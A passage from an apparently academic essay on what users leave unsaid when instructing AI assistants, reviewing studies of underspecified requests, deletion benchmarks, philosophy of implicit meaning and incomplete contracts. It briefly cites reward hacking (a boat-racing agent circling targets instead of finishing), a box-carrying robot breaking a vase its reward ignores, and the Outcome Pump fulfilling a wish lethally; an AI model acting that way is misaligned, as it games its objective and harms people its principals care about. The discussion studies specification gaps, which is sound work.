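The ceiling can be far above the accuracy anyone could achieve. In the office example, with 64 intents and 4 bits of uncertainty, the inequality puts the ceiling at about half, but the uncertainty is spread evenly over 16 intents, so the best possible guess is right once in 16 times. The ceiling is higher because it also covers the most favorable case with 4 bits of uncertainty, in which one intent has about half the probability and the other 63 share the rest.

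Cheng and Cotterell's first test on a natural language used the pronouns that Mandarin speakers leave out. For example, one person can ask another whether they have chewing gum without saying "you". The data were 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, either stated or dropped. Speakers dropped it in 20.3 percent of the lines. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant from the text of the line.

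A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there, and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85 percent of the time. Six openly available language models did hardly any better. All of them scored well below the calculated ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 0.93 in a caption and 0.94 in their main text, without explaining the difference.

The 85 percent is high mainly because four lines out of five contain the pronoun, which only has to be copied. If the rule gets all of those lines right, it gets only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right ((0.85 − 0.797) ÷ 0.203). On the same assumption, the ceiling for dropped pronouns would be between 66 and 70 percent.

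The ceiling may be slightly too low for these models. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible utterances (the 12 pronouns and the gap), but the models read the whole line, and its other words can contain clues. The researchers also assume, without testing, that viewers who saw the program knew who was meant.

The second test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which two people saw the same three color chips and one described a chip to the other. With a message such as "darkish red", the listener only had to pick one of three chips, but a reader without the chips has to guess the color itself. Cheng and Cotterell counted a guess as right if it came within 0.2 of the true color, on a scale where each of a color's three dimensions runs from 0 to 1. All six models scored below the ceiling of 0.70. But the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the listener picked the right chip, which removed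 every case where context wasn't enough.

Both tests use single messages, and the reader cannot ask questions. The largest model was small, at 14 billion parameters, but a larger one would face the same ceiling. The most important limit for assistants is that the reader has no context. An assistant with context C′, such as the conversation so far, some of the user's files or a record of earlier sessions, has uncertainty H(M | U, C′), which is on average no higher than H(M | U) and may be much lower. Cheng and Cotterell leave the ceiling for such readers to future work.

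### What real requests leave out

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) added missing details to real questions. They collected 86,052 questions with pictures from nine Korean websites and kept 653. A language model wrote explicit versions using web search, and three annotators checked them. For example, one person posted a photograph of a ceiling and asked how to remove "this". The explicit version specifies the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

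The explicit versions raised the scores of six models by 7.8 to 21.7 points out of 100. GPT-5, one of the strongest models tested, went from 48.0 to 57.6, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano went from 21.2 to 43.0. In a pilot study with 100 English questions, four models gained 3.2 to 6.6 points.

These gains partly reflect how badly the model used the context it had, so they don't measure how much information it lacked. The picture came with both versions of the question and already showed much of what the rewrite put into words. Poor use of that context would explain why the weakest model gained the most in Korean. Some rewrites also did part of the model's task, for example by naming the video game in a screenshot.

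The study also can't show how often people leave things out, because Choi and colleagues kept only 0.76 percent of the questions, and one of their filters removed those that models answered easily. The people asking were writing for others on a forum who would see the picture and knew Korean daily life, so their questions are good evidence of how people normally ask for help but weaker evidence of how they write to an AI.

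To estimate how often instructions leave out needed information, researchers have mostly used language models to sort logged queries. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. More than 23 percent lacked information so important that it would be difficult to answer well without it. One user, for example, wanted parking near 72nd Street but didn't name the city. The researchers suspect that the general public would leave out more, because many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

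In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sorted 3,580 queries from five collections into overlapping types. Only 1.87 percent were ambiguous ("What is a transformer?"), while 18.27 percent were incomplete, 18.69 percent depended on opinion or values, and 76.17 percent were open-ended. Three language models then labeled each query by whether it needed further context, and all three labeled 1,881 queries (53 percent) as needing it.

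The models also wrote follow-up questions for these queries, such as what the budget was for a trip to Switzerland, and kept an average of 9.32 per query. That average is close to the limit of ten, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how many details a typical query leaves out. People checked a sample and considered about 76 percent of the follow-up questions in it important.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, applied a similar classifier to four sets of test questions. It marked 15.9 percent as underspecified in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4 percent in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. But the classifier was right on only 71 to 77 percent of questions with known labels, and an error rate of about a quarter is larger than the whole share it found in TriviaQA. It also marked a question about the disease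 that killed a composer's father because historians disagree about the disease, even though the person who asked hadn't left anything out.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two standard benchmarks. In 88 percent of the real requests, users stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. The same was true of 7 percent of the benchmark problems. Only 5 percent of users said how the program should behave instead or why they wanted a new feature. Yet the real requests averaged 1,427 characters, perhaps because some users paste in long error messages, so a long request can still contain little information about what the user wants.

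By contrast, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that only 10 of 171 prompts about security and privacy depended on the rest of the conversation.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | Ambiguous queries | 1.9% |
| *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* | Prompts that depend on the rest of the conversation | 5.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Questions without a single clear interpretation | 15.9–53.4% |
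| Malaviya and colleagues | Queries that lack essential information | 18.3% |
| Herlihy and colleagues | Queries that lack an important factor | over 23% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Queries that need context, according to three models | 53% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Open-ended queries | 76.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Coding requests with little beyond a problem statement | 88% |

### Why no single percentage answers the question

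Malaviya and colleagues' figures run from 2 to 76 percent for the same queries, so differences between the collections aren't the main reason for the spread. An open-ended query allows many good answers, and the user may be happy with any of them. The query counts as underspecified only if the differences between those answers matter to that user, which a classifier can't determine from the query.

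The figures also depend on which defaults the researchers allow. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), a study of questions about data, counts a question without a date as sufficiently specified if the reader can assume the user wants recent data. Under a stricter rule, the same question would be underspecified. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), omissions matter less in a one-off prompt, where one satisfactory answer is enough, than in a developer's instructions for a product, which have to work in many situations.

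These studies count requests that leave something out. The share of the *intent* that a request leaves out is even harder to measure, because it depends on how one divides the intent into details. "Book a table for four on Friday" states two details. If the unstated details are the time, the town, the price and any allergies, the request states two of six. If one also counts the cuisine, the noise level and whether the table is indoors, the same request from the same user states two of nine.

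Measuring in bits solves part of this problem, because a detail that the reader can predict adds almost nothing. If the user only ever eats in one town and the assistant knows this, an instruction that leaves out the town omits zero bits. But the number of bits also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. The time of dinner is worth at most 1 bit if the only choice is between early and late, but up to 4 bits if it can be any of the 16 quarter-hours between six and ten o'clock.

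In the color game, the amount a message could leave open depended on how finely the colors were divided. With the widest tolerance that Cheng and Cotterell tried, the colors fell into 2 groups, and a message could leave at most 1 bit open. With the narrowest, they fell into 3,253 groups, and the maximum rose to almost 12 bits. A word like "purple" covers many shades, so it may be enough to choose between two groups but still leave many of the 3,253 possible. A sensible division would be the coarsest one that still separates the outcomes the user cares about, which differ between users. One person may accept a restaurant table at any time between seven and eight, while another needs a more specific time because they have a train to catch.

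The share also depends on the reader. In the office example, "Decline" leaves 4 bits, 2 bits or none, depending on who reads it. Even readers with the same context may differ in how much of it they can use. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano saw the same pictures and questions, but the explicit versions of the questions helped GPT-5-Nano far more. A figure for how much an instruction leaves out therefore has a definite meaning only for a given reader, set of possible intents and level of detail.

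### Why deleting a detail differs from leaving it out

To test how assistants deal with missing information, researchers often start with complete instructions and remove something. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes 599 queries made this way. One began as a question about the weather in Pittsburgh and became "What is the weather?" *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) contains 25,105 questions about tables, including one in which "how is the environment?" replaces "green coverage ratio." About 80 percent of these questions are underspecified, but only because the researchers chose to make that many. Herlihy and colleagues wrote artificial requests for movies, gifts and plants, and picked at random which of the imaginary user's requirements to reveal.

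Real users tend to leave out what they think the listener can recover, rather than omitting details at random. Someone who asks "What is the weather?" almost certainly means the weather where they are. Someone in Boston who wants the weather in Pittsburgh will name Pittsburgh. Deleting the city from that person's question leaves "What is the weather?", but people who ask that rarely mean the weather in another city.

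The invented figures from the Rational Speech Act example show how much difference this can make. Nine in ten of a user's restaurant bookings were for dinner. The user left out the meal in 64 percent of requests for dinner and 17 percent of requests for lunch. In 1,000 bookings, that gives:

| | User leaves out the meal | User states the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 579 | 321 |
| Lunch | 17 | 83 |

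An assistant that always assumes dinner will be wrong on 17 of the 596 requests where the user left out the meal, or 3 percent. A benchmark designer takes the other 404 requests, which name the meal, and deletes it. Lunch is common among these because it is the meal users bother to mention. The edited requests are worded like the 596, but the same assistant is wrong on 83 of the 404, or 21 percent, about seven times the earlier rate.

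This calculation assumes that users know what the assistant will take for granted. If they wrongly believe it knows about the peanut allergy, they will leave out a detail it can't guess, and a test that deletes details from instructions will be closer to reality. Such tests can also understate the problem, because a "complete" instruction contains only what somebody thought to write down. But for details with a strong default, they will usually make omission look more harmful than it is.

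In the second half of their study, Kim and colleagues took 381 benchmark problems that originally included every kind of information and removed details until the mix of information matched that of real requests. This lowered the success rate of seven models by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Restoring the description of the desired behavior to bug reports raised the success rate by about 8 points, while restoring the steps to reproduce the bug or the details of the user's system made no measurable difference.

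Real users leave out all of these. Omitting the details of the system seems efficient, since the agents did just as well without them. It is harder to judge whether omitting the desired behavior is efficient. The people who wrote the original reports chose to state it, perhaps because it wasn't obvious. When someone writes that a server crashes on empty input and asks the agent to fix it, the desired behavior may already be clear. Kim and colleagues matched how often users leave out each kind of information, but not when they do so. Their advice to state the desired behavior is sensible, since it usually takes only a sentence, but 6.4 points may overstate what real users lose by leaving it out.

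A better test would be to collect real requests and ask the people who sent them what they wanted. Choi and colleagues come closer to this than the deletion studies because their questions were incomplete to begin with. But a language model and annotators, not the people who had asked the questions, decided what was missing.

### How users adapt their wording to AI

Customers in one study explained about as much to chatbots as to human agents, although telling an assistant more could make up for its lack of context. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to both, using a language model to rate them on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar, but informativeness and explicitness differed by only half a percent, which was not statistically significant.

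Customer service is a weak test of whether people adjust to missing common ground. The human agent is a stranger too, so customers have little reason to explain more to a chatbot than to the agent. Comparing the chatbot with a colleague or spouse would be more informative, because people can normally leave much more unsaid with someone they know well.

Other evidence also suggests that people write to AI much as they write to each other. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users picked up the model's style about as much as people pick up each other's. The models imitated their users far more strongly.

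Users also form habits quickly. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. Most settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions and kept returning to phrases they had used early on. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. The researchers point out that a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost anything, so users get little sign that a different request would have worked better.

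Zhu and colleagues studied only the wording around a request, such as "help me" or "please", not the task itself or any text the user had pasted in. Users might therefore keep the same opening phrase for a year and still learn to add the deadline or the intended audience. But if what they leave out is as habitual as their phrasing, their requests will keep reflecting what they believed about the assistant in the first week.

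The clearest evidence on whether people write more or less as models improve comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to a model, with at least ten attempts each. People randomly assigned to DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer than those assigned to the older DALL-E 2, and their images were closer to the target. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of this improvement. The other half came from how people changed their prompts. When GPT-4 automatically rewrote the prompts, 58 percent of the gain disappeared.

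Jahani and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the capacity of the AI, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. Each unit of effort costs the user k. The best amount of effort is then

x* = ln(θs / k) / (θs)

They conclude that a more capable AI leads users to put in more effort. Their formula implies this only while θs is below about 2.7k. Above that, the best effort falls as θ rises. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best effort rises from 3.5 units at θ = 0.2 to a peak of 3.7 at θ = 0.27, then drops to 2.3 at θ = 1. A weak model fails to use much of the detail in a prompt, so typing it is hardly worthwhile. Detail improves the result more with a somewhat better model, but a very good one gets close to the right result from a shorter description.

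The image experiment would then belong to the rising part of the curve. It also left no room for efficient omission, because the model kept no memory between attempts and could learn what the target looked like only from the prompt. An assistant that improves by learning more about its user should have the opposite effect and make shorter instructions sufficient.

Longer prompts don't necessarily reveal more of the user's intent. According to *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), people using the image generator Midjourney wrote longer prompts as they went on, but also used more "magic words", stock phrases that add nothing to the content of the picture. Their later prompts were also more predictable to a language model. These users were partly learning which phrases the generator responded to, so prompt length is a poor guide to how fully they described the picture they wanted.

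## What users leave out because they have not decided or foreseen it

Efficient-communication theory assumes that speakers have a complete message in mind and shorten it, as when a user knows about a peanut allergy but doesn't mention it. The philosopher of language Jerrold Katz made this assumption explicit in 1977. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes Katz's example of "Thank God, he's gone," which can replace a long sentence explaining who the man is and what stupid question he has just asked. Katz held that such a longer sentence always exists, and that people rely on context mainly to save words.

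Sometimes, though, the user has no complete message to shorten. Someone who types "Book a table for four on Friday" may not have decided whether to sit on the terrace or indoors. They may not have foreseen that the restaurant would have only two tables for two, and they would never think to specify that it should serve them food.

A user may also leave something out because they forgot it, such as a birthday cake, or because they are deliberately leaving the choice to the assistant. These omissions can look the same in the instruction, but the user's reply would show the difference if the assistant asked.

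| Why the user left it out | What the assistant might ask | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot it | Is it a special occasion? | "Oh yes, we need a cake!" |
| Leaves it to the assistant | Which of these two Thai places? | "You choose." |
| Hasn't decided | Indoors or on the terrace? | "What's the terrace like?" |
| Didn't foresee it | Would two tables for two do? | "Hm. What about Saturday?" |
| Would never think to say it | Should they serve you food? | "What?" |

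A user who forgot to mention the cake had a complete intent. An efficient speaker would have mentioned it, so the theory doesn't explain the omission. A user who would be happy with either Thai restaurant has left out nothing that matters to them, so in that respect the instruction isn't underspecified.

Deliberate vagueness causes more trouble when the speaker does care about the result. The jurist Francis Lieber observed in 1839 that people sometimes word things vaguely so they can later choose whichever meaning suits them. A user who asks for "somewhere nice" and then complains about the choice is doing something similar, perhaps without realizing it.

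### What nobody would think to say

Lieber also imagined a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat." He listed eight things the servant has to understand. For example, the servant should go soon, buy the cut this household normally uses for soup, go to the usual butcher and bring back the change. The servant also has to understand that the money isn't a present, that the meat is for the family, and that nothing harmful should be added to it.

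Efficient omission explains why the housekeeper doesn't specify the cut of meat or the butcher. The housekeeper could easily name both, and would have to if the servant had started work that morning. Efficient omission explains less well why the instruction doesn't rule out harmful additions, such as poisoning the meat. A housekeeper doesn't think of that warning and then leave it out to save words, and a new servant needs it no more than an experienced one does.

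Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a similar example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. "I didn't mean that sort of game," the other person says. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, when giving the order. The complaint is fair even though the speaker surely need not have done so.

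In a 1980 passage that Recanati quotes, the philosopher John Searle describes someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife, and someone who is told to cut the cake and runs over it with a lawnmower. Neither has obeyed, although "cut" isn't ambiguous and the speaker meant it literally. What counts as cutting depends on what people normally do with grass and cakes. Recanati adds that if people routinely sliced grass into strips to sell to customers who wanted a lawn quickly, "cut the grass" could mean slicing it that way.

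Searle calls what speakers take for granted in this way the *Background*, and he thinks it is different from beliefs that people hold but leave unsaid. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he describes a visiting philosopher who doubted this until a small earthquake struck during his stay in Berkeley. The visitor realized he had taken it for granted that the ground stays still, without ever having believed or even supposed it.

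A defender of efficient communication can reply that the theory still predicts these omissions, because stating something nearly certain conveys almost no information. If only one servant in a million would otherwise tamper with the meat, a warning against it conveys about 0.0000014 bits. This reply seems right but incomplete. The housekeeper isn't trying to be brief, but says no more than someone who was. However, the warning is unnecessary only if the listener finds tampering as unthinkable as the housekeeper does.

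Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, by any physically possible route. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky explains that the wish sounds safe because people don't even consider plans they would find horrible.

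One reader objected that people leave burning buildings alive far more often than explosions throw them out, so a pump that only nudged the odds would usually produce an ordinary rescue. The objection is good, and it supports the information-theoretic reply. A machine that stays close to what normally happens has a prior that covers much of what the user never thought to say.

Yudkowsky's essay illustrates how little of what people care about occurs to them when they make a request. It is not evidence that an assistant would misread a plea to get someone's mother out of a fire, because, as Yudkowsky says in a note added in 2024, the essay concerns how complex human values are, not whether an AI could understand them.

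### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same difficulty in agreements between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this research to reward functions, the rules that tell an AI in training how much each action is worth. A complete contract would settle what happens in every possible situation, which no real contract does. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the parties presumably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

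People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, and they can't always describe a condition clearly enough for a court to check it. Thinking through unlikely cases also takes effort. Sometimes they leave a term open on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to all of these reasons for incomplete contracts in the design of AI rewards. For example, OpenAI rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to score by circling the targets without finishing the race. They conclude that such errors in reward design are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

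Users have the same reasons for leaving a typed instruction incomplete as designers have for leaving a reward function incomplete, although the instruction goes to an AI that has already learned a great deal about what people want. Suppose 20 things could go wrong with a restaurant booking, each with a 1 percent chance, and the user needs half a minute to decide what to do about each. Deciding everything in advance takes ten minutes. If the user waits until a problem comes up and then spends five minutes on it, the expected time is one minute (20 × 0.01 × 5). Waiting is sensible as long as someone consults the user before the problem does any damage.

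The same goes for preferences. A user who asks for a list of apartments would waste time deciding beforehand how much extra rent a balcony is worth, because the right answer depends on which apartments are available.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts work despite their gaps because the parties can rely on law and custom to fill them. In their example, a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, since nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human mover whose contract pays by the box will walk around the vase. She knows that she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, so her contract contains an implied term about breakage. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody will expect her to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

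A general rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough for the robot. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody minds if the vase breaks, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an AI needs to predict, as the mover does, which actions the people around it would condemn in the circumstances, rather than be given a fixed list of values. They offer no experiments, but their argument explains why a stranger can carry out an order that nobody has fully thought through.

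An assistant can fill some gaps much better than others by following outside norms. Under those norms, it shouldn't book a restaurant that has failed its hygiene inspection. It might also need to check with the user before splitting the party between two tables. But it can't use norms to work out whether this user would enjoy the terrace, because nobody would condemn booking a table there or indoors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a different task from learning a person's preferences.

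### Why more clauses don't finish the job

Users might try to fill the gaps by writing more. Lieber thought this would fail even for a request for soup meat, because the eight conditions would themselves need explaining. He recalled nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to be clear that he never manages to ask for anything.

Lawyers have come close to this in practice. In 1838 a boiler explosion killed a fireman on a Thames steamer, and the coroner's jury described the accident at great length, down to the half bushel of hot coals. A court still found the description defective because it gave no time for the explosion and said the man died "instantly", which the judges thought could mean the next day.

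In *Literal Meaning* (1978), Searle argues that a speaker can't state every assumption an instruction depends on. He imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, and getting it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic. He would say that the restaurant hadn't carried out his order. He could add "not encased in plastic" next time, but that doesn't exclude concrete, and the waiter may wonder whether a takeaway box counts as encasing. Searle argues that such additions never end, because the assumptions have no fixed number, so a speaker would never know when to stop, and because every clause that states one assumption depends on others.

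This regress contradicts Katz's claim that a fully explicit sentence is always available. Recanati points out that it also seems to contradict a principle Searle defended in the 1960s, that people can say whatever they can mean. Searle denied that there was a conflict.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle rejects the objection that sentences have a definite meaning without any Background and are merely incomplete. On that view, someone told "Go cut that mountain" should reply "How do you want me to cut it?" rather than "I don't understand." Searle answers that if the sentence were merely incomplete, adding more sentences would bring it closer to completeness, and it doesn't. He also argues that nobody can apply the word "cut" without taking for granted that some objects are solid and that tools can penetrate them. He thinks these assumptions can't be part of the word's meaning, because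 the meaning didn't change when people started cutting with lasers.

Searle's claim that additions don't help is too strong for practical purposes. "Cut the grass with the mower" still depends on the Background, but it rules out the knife. Wittgenstein had already given a better account of clarification in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he says that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, not every misunderstanding that someone could imagine. "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well without a chalk line around the spot. Someone can imagine an abyss behind their front door without having a reason to check for one every time they go out.

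By this standard, "one guest can't eat peanuts" is worth adding to a booking because it prevents a mistake that could easily happen, even though it doesn't specify whether the kitchen may use peanut oil. A clause forbidding the restaurant to poison the other guests isn't worth adding, because the restaurant wouldn't do that anyway. Wittgenstein says that a signpost is in order if it fulfills its purpose under normal circumstances, and those include travelers who have learned to follow the pointing end. An instruction can therefore be sufficient for one reader and not for another. No list of clauses would be long enough for the Outcome Pump. Searle doesn't think that the regress makes ordinary communication impossible either.

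### What the user would have said if asked

If a user's intent includes conditions they never considered but would insist on, that intent depends on what they would have said if asked. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact about what someone would have said.

Wittgenstein accepts that there is sometimes an answer to what a person would have said about a case they never considered. He imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. The teacher protests that he meant 1002 to come next, although he probably never thought about that number. Wittgenstein takes the teacher's claim to mean that he would have said "1002" if asked at the time, and he doesn't doubt it. He compares it to someone's claim that they would have jumped into the water after a person who fell in.

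Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that because a human brain isn't infinitely complicated, a finite description would cover every judgment a person would make. If he is right, the whole intent behind a wish is definite, though far too large to write down.

But Wittgenstein also thinks that some meanings have no exact boundary to discover. If someone else drew a sharp line around what counts as a game, Wittgenstein says he couldn't accept it as the line he had always had in mind, because he had never wanted to draw one. He compares this to making a sharp copy of a blurred picture. Several sharp rectangles would match a blurred red rectangle equally well, and if the colors merge completely, any shape is as good as any other.

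Yudkowsky's own questions about the fire suggest the same difficulty. Would it be acceptable to save the mother at the cost of a convicted murderer's life, or of two murderers' lives, or of every copy of a Bach fugue? Many people would have no answer ready, and their eventual answer could depend on how someone asked. The brain's finiteness implies at most that a finite description covers a person's response to each version of the question, not that the responses agree.

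In 1873, a Pennsylvania court heard a dispute between two congregations that had agreed to build a church together for divine service. One of them later opened a Sunday school in it, and the other sued. Nobody in the neighborhood had thought of Sunday schools when the congregations made the agreement. Someone would have had to describe a Sunday school to the founders before asking what they thought of it, and their answer might have depended on the description. The court instead relied on how the congregations had understood and used the building over the years, and decided against the school.

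If a user would give the same answer however they were asked, it is reasonable to treat that answer as part of their intent. Gambling at dice with the children and serving a hamburger in solid plastic are therefore mistakes. If the answer would change with the question, asking partly creates the preference. For example, one assistant might show the user a photograph of the terrace at sunset and another might mention the wind, and they could get different answers, neither of them false. A benchmark that scores assistants against a single "true" intent is therefore fair for the dice example but not for the terrace example.

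### Which omissions the theory explains

Efficient-communication theory explains why users leave out details they have already decided and expect the assistant to infer. It also predicts that they won't state background conditions, even though they don't have these in mind and so aren't leaving them out to save words.

The theory doesn't address undecided preferences or unforeseen problems, because its models start with a meaning that the speaker already has. Leaving such things open can save just as much effort, but the effort saved is that of making up one's mind, while the models measure the effort of producing and understanding words. When the user hasn't decided about the terrace, there may be a lot of uncertainty even for a reader with the full context, H(M | U, C), and no search through the user's files will remove it.

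Nobody has measured how much of what instructions leave out is missing because users have not decided or foreseen it. The three-quarters of queries that Malaviya and colleagues classed as open-ended may include many from users who would accept any good answer and many from users who will learn what they want only by seeing one. According to the central argument, part of the intent must reach the assistant by some means other than the instruction. An undecided user has to form that part first, perhaps by answering a question or seeing a draft. Which of the two is better depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

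## How well assistants infer what was not said

An assistant that has only the instruction infers the rest from its prior. A language model gets most of it from learning to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train the model further on human feedback, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. A model can learn from the text that people who book a table for Friday usually want dinner, and from the feedback that people like a long answer to begin with a summary.

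If efficient-communication theory is right, the people who wrote a model's training text left out what their readers could infer, just as users do when they give instructions. The model therefore has to learn this unstated information from text that omits it.

### What writers don't bother to mention

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) called this distortion *reporting bias*. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that collected general facts from text extracted the fact that a person may have eyes over 900,000 times, but that a person may have a spleen only 1,568 times.

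They gave two reasons for the bias. Writers following Grice's maxim of quantity leave out what readers already assume, such as that people breathe. Writers also choose subjects that interest people, so they write about murder often.

They also pointed out that text conveys obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A system that only counts explicit statements misses these clues, but a model that learns to predict whole passages can use them.

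Later researchers tested how language models handle what speakers leave out, often using colors. Speakers tend to omit "yellow" when they mention a yellow banana, so "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that the language models of the time exaggerated this kind of distortion, called reporting bias, by about 5 percent. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put similar questions to the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone.

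Judging how likely an event is may be harder for models than judging whether it is possible. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models easily recognized impossible events, which rarely appear in text, but had more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because people write so often about unlikely events. An assistant filling in an unstated detail mostly has to choose among possible options, so it has to judge which is most likely.

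More recent evidence comes from models that handle images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined captions, whose writers rarely mention where things are or what is missing. For example, a person captioning a picture of a dog and a cat is unlikely to write "there are no parrots". In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1 percent described a spatial relation and 0.1 percent used a negation. The best models they tested identified spatial relations almost perfectly, but the highest score on negation was 65 percent, in a test that people found trivial. Within one older family of models, more data and larger models hardly helped with negation. When the instructions asked caption writers to include a negation, the share of captions with one rose from 2 to 52 percent.

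That study used captions rather than instructions, and its newest models date from 2024. Overall, the evidence suggests that large models have learned much of what writers leave unsaid, though reporting bias still leaves some gaps. Having this knowledge doesn't guarantee that they use it when carrying out a task.

### Sixty requirements

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Chenyang Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. To find plausible requirements, they collected published prompts, had GPT-4o brainstorm ways each task could go wrong, and had it look for mistakes in the output of smaller models. Three people then picked the requirements they considered important, which left 20 per task. One was to begin with a summary, and another was to warn travelers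 about the weather.

Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a language model then checked whether each output met each requirement. In a sample that people also checked, the language model's results matched theirs 95.6 percent of the time.

In 41.1 percent of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time, which is a strict standard. On average, leaving a requirement out made models 22.6 percent less likely to meet it.

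Models did best on format requirements, meeting the standard in 70.7 percent of cases, perhaps because developers train these habits into them. They did worst on conditional requirements, at 22.9 percent. For example, a weather warning is useful only for some trips, so a model has to identify which ones.

The requirements from published prompts were easier, and models met the standard on 65.2 percent of them without being told. The people who wrote those prompts had apparently used many of their words to request things the model would have done anyway. An efficient speaker who knew the model's habits wouldn't do this, but the writers may have had weaker models in mind or wanted to be safe.

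Stating requirements makes sense as insurance, because models met unstated ones less consistently. When Yang and colleagues switched from one version of a model to another, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, unstated "skimmable" formatting became 48 percent less likely. Results also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated. Leaving something out is efficient only as long as the reader keeps filling it in the same way, which is less certain with an assistant than with a friend because a new model version can change an assistant's habits overnight.

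Users may not notice such a change for some time. Suppose a requirement matters in one in five requests, and the model violates it half the time when it matters. One output in ten is then wrong, and a user would have to read 29 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Stating every requirement was not a reliable remedy. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but models also missed some that did not. For instance, GPT-4o largely stopped using analogies and examples, although the prompt asked for them.

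The researchers then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state. Its prompts were over 40 percent shorter than the full list, and Llama's average score rose by 3.8 percent. The search in effect arrived at the first premise of the central argument, leaving out what the model would fill in and stating the rest.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. The rotation also left out requirements regardless of how obvious they were. Like other tests that delete details, it may therefore make omission look more harmful than it is.

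### Research questions with something missing

A missing detail can do more damage when an assistant works for a long time before anyone sees the result. Deep research agents, for example, search the web in many steps before writing a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first had three junior researchers use one for two weeks and rephrase each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, in 45 percent of those cases, a precise technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

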